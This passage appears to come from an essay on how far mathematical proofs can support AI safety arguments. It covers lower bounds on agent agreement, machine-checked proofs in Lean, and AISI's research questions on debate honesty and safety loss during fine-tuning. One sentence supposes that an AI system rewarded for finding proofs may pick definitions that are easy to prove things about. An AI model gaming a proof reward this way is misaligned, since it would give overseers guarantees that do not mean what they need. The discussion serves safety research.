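A theorem about all algorithms can still mislead, because it often concerns only the hardest problems. Anyone who had applied Nayebi's principle to the cryptographic results about learning neural networks would have abandoned deep learning. His lower bound shows that agents can't *always* agree efficiently, but they may still usually manage it on the tasks people care about. He partly accepts this, since he advises looking for tasks with helpful structure and adds that making a sandwich requires less agreement than running a nuclear power plant. The comparison with the number of atoms is even weaker evidence, because it describes what the procedure can "currently" require, and someone may find a better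 procedure.

Wrongly trusting a positive result is also usually more harmful than wrongly trusting a negative one. It may lead people to deploy a dangerous system, whereas rejecting a method that would have worked does less harm unless they replace it with something less safe. It is therefore reasonable to act on a negative result with weaker evidence that it applies than a positive one would need, and to treat it as a reason to look for structure in the problem before giving up the method.

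### What AI-generated proofs change

AI systems can now write difficult proofs, and software such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Such checking should remove errors like those in the convergence proofs of UCT and Adam. In Ord and colleagues' terms, it makes the calculations reliable but leaves doubts about the theory and the model. Suppose the calculations have a 99% chance of being right, and the theory and model have a 95% chance of being adequate. The argument then has a 5.95% chance of being unsound, which perfect checking would reduce only to 5%.

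Proofs that are easy to produce could help more if they covered algorithms closer to the ones people use. An AI system might, for example, extend Liu's convergence proof for Adam to work without random learning rates. Each such result would make the safety argument less reliant on analogy and bring a theory of deep learning itself closer.

AI systems could also make weak analogies easier to support. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether "aligned" in the theorem means what they want. An AI system rewarded for finding proofs may choose definitions that are easy to prove things about. And if it generates 100 idealised models, and each has a 5% chance of matching an experiment by luck, about five will match. Developers would need to choose the model before they see the result, or test it again on a new experiment.

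The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invites work on several of these gaps through its Alignment Project, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents as a targeted research investment. In its agenda, AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest available hardware, so that proofs apply to real systems instead of "theoretical proxies" such as Solomonoff's ideal learner. It also asks whether theorists can limit how quickly a model loses its safety constraints during further fine-tuning, and whether they can relate an adversary's power to the worst harm a system's mistakes could cause.

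Other questions concern debate. Prover-estimator debate is supposed to make a model honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases. AISI asks how to keep the error rate at ε once the model is in use, and how to restrict what the model can do in the remaining cases. The guarantee holds only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium in the theorem, so AISI also asks whether learning theory can detect that a model is stuck in a local minimum instead, which would let developers measure something the proof assumes.
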